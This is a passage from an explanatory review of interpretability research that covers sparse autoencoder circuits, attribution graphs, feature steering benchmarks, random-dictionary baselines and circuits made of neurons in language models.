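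Latent circuits are therefore partly specific to their tasks. Ablating them still considerably harms performance on other tasks, perhaps because three of the tasks are multiple-choice and may share latents for handling answer letters. The results may also understate how much the model relies on its latents. Li and Subramani placed an SAE after every layer and held each error term at its original value, so information from the unedited run kept re-entering the model after the ablation. At one layer, the error term contained 53% of the variance.

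### Attribution graphs for single prompts

If the important latents differ between examples, it may be better to build a circuit for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such circuits, called attribution graphs, for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The latents in these graphs come from a transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so the latents describe a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one.

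Replacing all the MLP blocks with these predictions gives what the team calls a replacement model. On a set of test prompts chosen because the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but not very confidently, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. To study one prompt, the team also added the error terms back as constants and froze both the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) and the divisors used in normalisation. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the latents explain the output.

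With these parts frozen, the input to each latent is a simple sum. The contribution of latent s to a later latent t is:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the fixed paths from s to t. If s has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. The full graph is too large to read, so the team removed the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and lowered the share of behaviour the graph explained by about 20%.

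The researchers then grouped similar latents by hand, because a single latent often covered only some of the relevant cases. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Grouping makes a graph readable, but it makes it harder to test whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

### Checking a graph in the original model

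A graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its predictions by editing latents in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit route, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 helped activate latents for the combination 6 + 9, which promoted sums ending in 5.

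Ameisen and colleagues set the latents for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their usual values. As the graph predicted, activity along the last-digit route fell, while the route for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. The team advised against reading too much into the exact digits. The 98 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9 combined with the original tens digit, but suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment supports the claim that the two routes are separate, but gives less support to any detailed account of how they produce the answer.

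Several of the team's choices made the checks more likely to succeed. They often had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. When they inserted latents that were not active on the prompt, they often used activations well above the usual range. They typically tried several ranges of layers for an edit and used the one with the largest effect.

These experiments also kept the original attention patterns, which makes direct connections almost certain to pass. Suppose a graph shows latent A activating B, and B activating C. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the connection between them is a fixed sum in both models. Checking whether C also falls is a more informative test.

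In a broader check on 20 prompts, the team ablated every latent in each graph and measured the effect on later latents. For each pair of latents, they compared this effect with the influence shown in the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which latents strongly affect which others. But the comparison ignored signs, so it does not test whether the graphs correctly distinguish connections that activate a latent from those that suppress it.

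Many graphs are not useful enough to reach this stage. The Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A common problem is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", back to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model had recognised the right year. In another case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

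### The same output by another route

A replacement can also be accurate and still work differently from the original. Suppose the first layer of a model writes the number 3 into the residual stream, and the second layer's MLP block copies that number to its output. A cross-layer latent could read the 3 at the first layer and supply the second layer's output directly. The two versions agree for any number the first layer writes, and setting that number to zero has the same effect in both. But if an experimenter lowers the number to 2 between the two layers, the original MLP block outputs 2, while the latent still supplies 3.

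Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven successive Copenhagen latents. Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthened each other over later layers. In the cross-layer version, the Copenhagen latents collapsed into the first layer and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. If the original model does use mutual reinforcement across layers, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but describes a different mechanism.

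The team acknowledges that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism, so it measured the difference by making the same edits in both models. One layer after an edit, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over later layers, the directions of the changes gradually diverged, and their sizes came to differ drastically. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstructed the original activations better.

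Marks and colleagues' circuits are less exposed to this problem because the model's own layers still carry out every step between one SAE and the next. Researchers testing an attribution graph also have to edit the points between the first latent and the final answer, where the two routes differ, because both routes may predict the same result.

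## Steering the model along a latent's direction

Researchers can steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, or by clamping the latent at a high value, while the model generates text. Someone who only wants to change the model's output may not need to trace a circuit, which takes a lot of work. Steering produced the best-known demonstrations of SAEs, but results have been much more mixed since researchers began testing hundreds or thousands of latents at a time.

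### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it also fires on pictures of the bridge (*Golden Gate Claude*) and on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the team clamped the latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

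In another, subtler example, they asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. It normally answered "Walk". When they clamped a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

General damage to a model is unlikely to make it talk about one particular bridge, so this is good evidence that the latent's direction has a specific effect. But the team picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how many other latents would work as well.

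### Latents related to social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) tested whether steering could be useful in practice, using 29 latents related to social biases. The team steered with each latent at a range of strengths and gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce accuracy, although the model scored highest without steering. Turning up a latent for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's scores for nine kinds of social bias.

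Steering with other latents was less predictable. A latent whose label mentioned discrimination could change the model's answers about discrimination without making them reliably more or less biased. The team also found that steering changed outputs it was not meant to change. They concluded that labels based on when a latent fires are only hypotheses about the concept it represents.

The model still works in the range from −5 to 5, but that doesn't mean steering works throughout it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a latent with no effect would pass the MMLU test perfectly.

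### Comparing steering with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both sides together and compared SAEs with other ways to control a model. It used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with GemmaScope SAEs at two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 latents and their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of latents.

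For each label, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the team steered it at 14 different strengths. Another language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. A response that is only about the Golden Gate Bridge and doesn't follow the instruction therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other five to measure the score.

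They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that the method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
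| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Steering with SAE latents scored less than a fifth as high as asking the model to include the concept. It also did worse than steering with the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it. With every method that adds a direction to the activations, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

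Directions that detected a concept well did not always steer towards it well. The linear probe was one of the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. In the terms introduced earlier for encoder and decoder directions, the probe's direction is a filter and the difference between averages is closer to a pattern. This may be why the difference between averages steered more than twice as well as the probe, even though the two were equally good at detection.

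The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage in some ways. Gemma's developers trained the chat models to follow prompts, and the other trained methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The SAE labels may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions often name a particular token and miss broader concepts. A latent with a strong and consistent effect that its label doesn't mention still gets a concept rating of 0. A low score can therefore mean that the latent has no effect, that steering damages the model, or that the label is wrong.

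### Input latents and output latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because Wu and colleagues had steered with unsuitable latents. They distinguished latents that mainly respond to tokens in the input from latents that mainly promote tokens in the output, and defined a score for each role.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction. Call this list ℓ. For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences in which the latent fired strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens, then:

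S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. In each run they found the token from ℓ that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then:

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(original)

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Before steering, the best token from ℓ has rank 10,000 and a probability of 0.0001, so P is 0.00009. After steering, it has rank 1 and a probability of 0.5, so P and the output score are both almost exactly 0.5.

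One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary", and its top tokens are also forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Strong steering makes the model write "school school school", as though the preceding word were "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" as its top tokens. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

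The team measured 100 latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. Few latents scored high on both, though the paper gives no percentage. Steering with even those often had unexpected effects. One latent with "contact" as its top token made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

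The team counted how many of a latent's top tokens appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores above 0.9. Part of this increase is expected, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those same tokens.

AxBench provides a more independent check. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score by 86% at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold because it compares the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, not with its own unfiltered scores. Its unfiltered scores may be higher than theirs because it used different instructions or a different model as judge. These differences also make it risky to compare its scores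 with Wu and colleagues' figures for other methods.

The filter also removes concepts from the evaluation. Wu and colleagues scored the other methods on every concept, but scored the filtered SAE only on concepts whose latent passed. The result shows that some SAE latents steer well and that the filter can find them with little compute. It doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose latent fails the filter.

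### Describing latents by what they do

If a latent's label is misleading, relabeling the latent may be more useful than replacing it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares three ways to write a label. In the usual method, a language model writes the label from the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. The second method instead uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the latent's logit-lens ranking. The third clamps the latent at a high value on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

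One test of whether a description captured a latent's effect used three sets of text, one produced by steering with that latent and two by steering with other latents chosen at random. The strengths were adjusted so that steering changed the model's predictions by a similar amount in all three cases. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

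For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked correctly for 49% of the usual descriptions, 57% of those based on the logit lens and 55% of those based on changed logits. Combinations of the methods reached about 66%. If the judge guesses at random whenever a description gives no clue, the usual descriptions were informative about the effect for only about a quarter of latents, and the best combinations for about half. This result supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that poor labels lowered the SAE scores in AxBench, because most of the usual descriptions came from Neuronpedia, as did AxBench's labels.

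The usual method was generally better at describing when a latent fires. That description and a description of what the latent promotes can both be right. For example, one latent fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, which suggests that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team also compared firing-based and logit-lens descriptions by hand for 100 latents. The two were similar for 41% of the latents, and for 23% the logit lens gave a more general version of the same concept. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear connection. The team included only latents whose descriptions had passed both of its tests, so disagreement is probably more common among latents in general.

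### Better labels from firing patterns

Labels based on firing can still predict the effects of steering well if they are accurate enough. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it fired, and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

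They then ran AxBench on these latents in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. For several forums, the latents' overall scores were about as high as LoRA's but lower than prompting's. On the concept rating alone, the latents scored almost as high as prompting. Leaving out the output-score filter changed the results only modestly, so choosing a latent whose firing closely matched a human tag was often enough to find one that could produce the concept.

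This seems to contradict AxBench, where selecting latents by detection didn't improve steering. But Wu and colleagues had to choose a latent for every concept on their list, even if none fitted well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and their tags were often simple topics such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags were probably easier to write about. Like Wu and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent, but they used 20 responses per strength instead of 10.

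The result suggests that, for well-labelled latents on common topics, the effect of steering often matches what the latent fires on. It doesn't show how often this holds across a whole dictionary. The authors describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it over prompting in production.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model could predict, from a latent's description, whether the latent fired on new text. They measured steering with the AxBench score, averaged over 100 latents from each SAE.

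They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the SAEs two at a time. If there are no ties, it is:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was τ = 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two SAEs therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, where τ was 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active latents, it was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

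The team also proposed a new way to choose latents for steering, based on how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely token:

ΔC = −log p_top(steered) + log p_top(original)

If steering raises the top token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is about −1.4. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so a latent that makes the model repeat a meaningless token could also produce a large change.

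| Model | No selection | Selection by output score | Selection by confidence change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but this number is a gap in percentage points. Selection by output score raised the original steering scores by an average of 75%, and selection by confidence raised them by 128%. Selection by confidence therefore gave scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than selection by output score in the three models. Some of this advantage could come from picking the best of several noisy results, because the team divided latents into tiers by the size of ΔC, tested subsets for steering and kept the best one for each SAE.

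After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores are a poor guide to which SAE will steer best. This conclusion is reasonable for choosing a dictionary, but the result is weaker evidence about individual latents, because the interpretability score still described the whole SAE while the new steering score covered only the selected latents. An SAE could have many latents that are hard to interpret and a few that are both easy to interpret and good for steering.

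### Repeating the demonstrations on Llama

These benchmarks average over many latents, so they can hide how individual ones fail. Ronge and colleagues examined single latents by trying to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' results with LlamaScope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B.

Steering worked in the basic demonstrations. A latent for coffee in layer 18 fired on English, German and Japanese text about the drink. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a steering strength of 2, it wrote about coffee, and at −2 it no longer mentioned coffee when continuing a prompt about a Brazilian crop. Steering with more abstract latents also worked as expected, including one for regret and sadness and one for hypothetical statements.

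Other latents had labels that didn't fit. A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it would normally have written "coffin". The latent's effect matched what it fired on, and only the label was wrong. Two other latents, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label but fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects.

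Sometimes the effect depended unexpectedly on the strength. The model originally named baseball as its favourite sport. Steering with a tennis latent changed the answer to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at a strength of 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, but hot tea, followed by coffee, at 6 and 8. By 8, the model's grammar was starting to break down. With a latent for "pigeons and airborne topics", the model named the American robin, not a pigeon, as an example of a bird at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

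These are individual examples, chosen as warnings and not to estimate how often steering fails. They all use the same random seed, and there is no comparison with steering by random latents. Little favored baseball over soccer as the model's answer, so almost any small edit might have changed it. The coffin example is more convincing because it follows from a clear pattern in when the latent fires.

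Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers had little effect. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers. One possible explanation is that latent activations in Llama grow with depth, so a steering strength that is large in the middle of the model may be small near the end. Arad and colleagues scaled their edits to the largest latent activation at each layer, which would avoid this problem. They also used a different model.

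### One direction, four tasks

Even when steering works at the right strength and in the right direction, it may not reveal anything the model normally does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector v and four strengths, each for a different task. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Adding v to the model's activations at any of the four strengths steered the model towards the task for that strength and not the other three.

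This conflicts with the usual interpretation of steering, in which a direction represents a concept and the amount added sets the concept's intensity. If v represented negative sentiment, adding more of it should make the text more negative, not make the model switch to another task. Adding two directions together doesn't always combine their effects either. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

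Suppose that on ordinary text, the activation's component along v is always between 0 and 1. In a later layer, one neuron switches on when this component exceeds 3 and makes the model write negative text. A second neuron switches on above 6, cancels the first and makes the model write in French. Steering the component to 4 produces negative text and steering it to 7 produces French, so an experimenter could find good evidence for labelling v either "negative text" or "French". But like the emergency switch in the thermometer example, neither neuron switches on for ordinary text, so the model uses v for neither purpose. Hewitt's vectors may work differently.

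One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors by gradient descent, specifically to produce the four tasks. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so there is no reason to expect it to find such unusual directions. Hewitt replies that SAE directions aren't more natural in any clear sense, and that directions trained to steer usually steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out his examples.

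Nobody trained the Golden Gate Bridge latent to make the model write about the bridge, so the match between its firing and its effect is hard to explain as a coincidence, much as Bricken and colleagues argued for their latents. In the steering experiments described earlier, the effects of pairs of SAE latents also added up almost exactly. Hewitt's result still shows that successful steering isn't enough evidence on its own that a model uses a direction, especially if the experimenter tried many strengths and reported the best one, but it doesn't show that SAE latents behave like his vectors.

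Some SAE latents can steer a model but rarely or never fire on ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 1,850 latents in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia lists as dead because no text in its dataset activates them. The team wrote prompts using descriptions and tokens taken from the latents' effects on the output, and these prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP-output latents. Of the 576 latents they revived, 423 fired on a prompt with only one token after the marker that starts every text. For some of these, steering produced text that matched the description. A latent that almost never fires outside such prompts can't contribute much to the model's usual answers, even if it steers well.

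## Comparisons with random dictionaries and ordinary neurons

Many directions in a model's activation space change the output if an experimenter pushes along them hard enough, and a search through thousands of directions will probably find some that change it in the desired way. A latent's effect is therefore weak evidence that SAE training helped until researchers run the same test on a competing set of directions. Earlier experiments usually used other latents from the same SAE as random controls. These controls can show that a latent stands out within its dictionary, but not that the dictionary is better than a random one or the model's own neurons.

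### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions, also tested SAEs on real language models. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three kinds of baseline in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when each latent should fire.
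- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random and never change. The SAE learns the decoder directions and how high the dot product must be for a latent to fire.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Most of the work used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. The table shows average scores over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token. "Matched" random directions have the same covariance as real activations, and the other random directions are uniform.

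| SAE | Causal editing | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 85% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 79% |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 48% |
| Frozen decoder | 0.562 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 43% |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.554 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 57% |

Causal editing is the RAVEL score from the swapping experiments, where an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. Probing is the accuracy of a simple classifier at detecting a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from the one or five latents that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

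The team measured interpretability in the usual way, by testing how well descriptions of 200 latents per SAE predicted where those latents fire. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, with baseline scores of 0.73 on editing and 0.69 on probing against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the matched frozen decoder, the best baseline on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything.

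The results in the appendix are more mixed. They compare two types of SAE with five versions of the baselines at three layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of these 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on probing. On editing, it never significantly beat the soft-frozen decoder, but it beat the fully frozen baselines in 20 of 24 comparisons. The other four come from one type of SAE at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where even the trained version scored only 0.511, barely better than an edit with no effect.

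The scores also varied between runs. At layer 12, the trained SAE would have had to score about 0.08 higher than the soft-frozen one on editing for the difference to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking result, but it is also the least random baseline. Each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37°. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the SAE can still learn a great deal within the limit.

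Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within 37° of any starting direction. This rules out learning the exact direction, but a partial match is still possible and may be enough to change an answer.

They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a rotation of at most 18°, the editing score was 0.681, three-quarters of the way from the frozen decoder's 0.562 to the trained SAE's 0.720. Even small learned adjustments therefore seem to matter for this test.

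Ordinary training doesn't move decoder directions very far at first either. After 10% of training, one SAE the team followed already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet the cosines between its decoder directions and their starting directions were still mostly near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs mostly learn to combine nearly random directions without discovering new ones. But if trained directions stay this close to their starting points, an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder resembles a slightly restricted ordinary SAE, so their similar scores aren't surprising.

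The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of random directions, although its encoder still learns from real activations. Its editing score was only slightly above 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, while the trained SAE scored 0.720. The frozen encoder scored 0.641, so its gain over 0.5 was about two-thirds of the trained SAE's.

Random directions can edit facts because they can be combined to produce the needed change. Suppose changing a fact requires adding (1, 0) to the activation, and the dictionary contains the random directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding 0.625 times each gives exactly (1, 0), although neither direction represents the fact. A dictionary with 32 times as many latents as dimensions offers many such combinations for the trained mask, which selects the latents to swap. A successful edit is therefore partly due to the mask.

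### Circuits made of neurons

Random directions are an easy baseline for a dictionary to beat. The model's neurons are a more demanding comparison, because training fitted them to perform the model's computation and finding them takes no extra work.

An MLP block computes one activation for each neuron. It then multiplies the list of activations by a matrix, the down projection, to get the shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream. Each neuron thus adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector, much as a latent adds a multiple of its decoder direction.

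*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier circuit studies compared latents with entries of the block's output instead of with these neurons. This matters for Marks and colleagues' finding that circuits need far fewer latents than neurons, because a circuit made of output entries can need several entries to preserve the effect of one neuron. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and the output vector (0.5, −1, 0.3) changes three output entries, by 1, −2 and 0.6, and the circuit needs all three.

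Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement tests on Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope SAEs. For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 prompt pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits made of latents.

The remaining gap closed when the team estimated effects with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP treats attention patterns, normalisation divisors and the curved part of each neuron's response as constants while computing the gradient, so it needs only one backward pass instead of the ten the team had used. The team still tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of latents from SAEs on the MLP outputs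 needed to be about the same size. RelP also slightly improved these latent circuits, so the gap didn't close merely because the team used a better search method for neurons than for latents. The results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and a dictionary with four times as many latents made little difference in the smaller model.

The neurons may even have been at a slight disadvantage, because the circuits of latents could again include error terms. However, all four tests concern subject-verb agreement. Even a circuit with few neurons can also be hard to interpret. When the team also limited the connections between neurons, it needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Some neurons in these circuits had clear roles, such as one that fires on plural nouns in several languages, but others had automatically generated labels with no obvious link to grammar.

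In a second study, the team traced how the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found 257 influential neurons, of which 23 had meaningful labels and fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. The team chose the strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times the neurons' usual activations, which makes success easier to find. It then steered a single "say a capital" neuron at between 0 and 2 times its usual activation, which is closer to the natural range. In most of 50 similar questions, this could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

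### Steering with neurons

If neurons work as well as latents in circuits, they might also be useful for steering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this by using a neuron's output vector as the steering direction. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without training on labelled examples, using the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly, its automatic description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's output.

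These neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained methods differ greatly at steering, and Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines beat SAEs, so these results don't show how neurons compare with SAE latents. A neuron's output vector is a real part of the model, but Hewitt's warning against treating steering as evidence of use applies to neurons too.

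Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the main reason for preferring latents to neurons, which is that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that what a neuron added to the residual stream combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B looks incoherent from its inputs but has a consistent output, adding "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention John.

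*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that we can study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE to untangle them. In the accompanying experiments, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model from Alibaba's Qwen series, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also tested whether descriptions of neurons captured the activity the model depends on. They ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Most studies of SAE latents test labels less directly, by checking only whether they predict firing.

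A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token when loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if individual neurons are readable, the full computation may be harder to follow in larger models.

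### Weak tests or uninformative latents

These results may mean that the tests are too weak to distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, or that SAE training adds little causal information to what random directions and neurons already provide.

Several details suggest that the tests are weak. A trained mask can make up for poor directions, and a search through 73,728 latents will find some that happen to track a concept. At two of the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, editing scores were close to 0.5 for every SAE, so the test barely distinguished them. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

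But the tests can detect some differences. The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse at layer 12. In Mueller and colleagues' swaps, supervised directions usually scored well above latents, so a better dictionary could have scored higher. Weak tests therefore can't fully explain why trained latents did no better than neurons in those swaps.

The neuron results are stronger evidence that SAE training adds little, at least for subject-verb agreement, where it didn't produce smaller circuits. Latents may still carry causal information, because neurons may themselves be good units, and latents that match them could be good units too. The most defensible conclusion is that SAE training adds some causal information compared with fully random directions, but the exact decoder directions matter less than researchers often assume, and latents have no demonstrated causal advantage over neurons.

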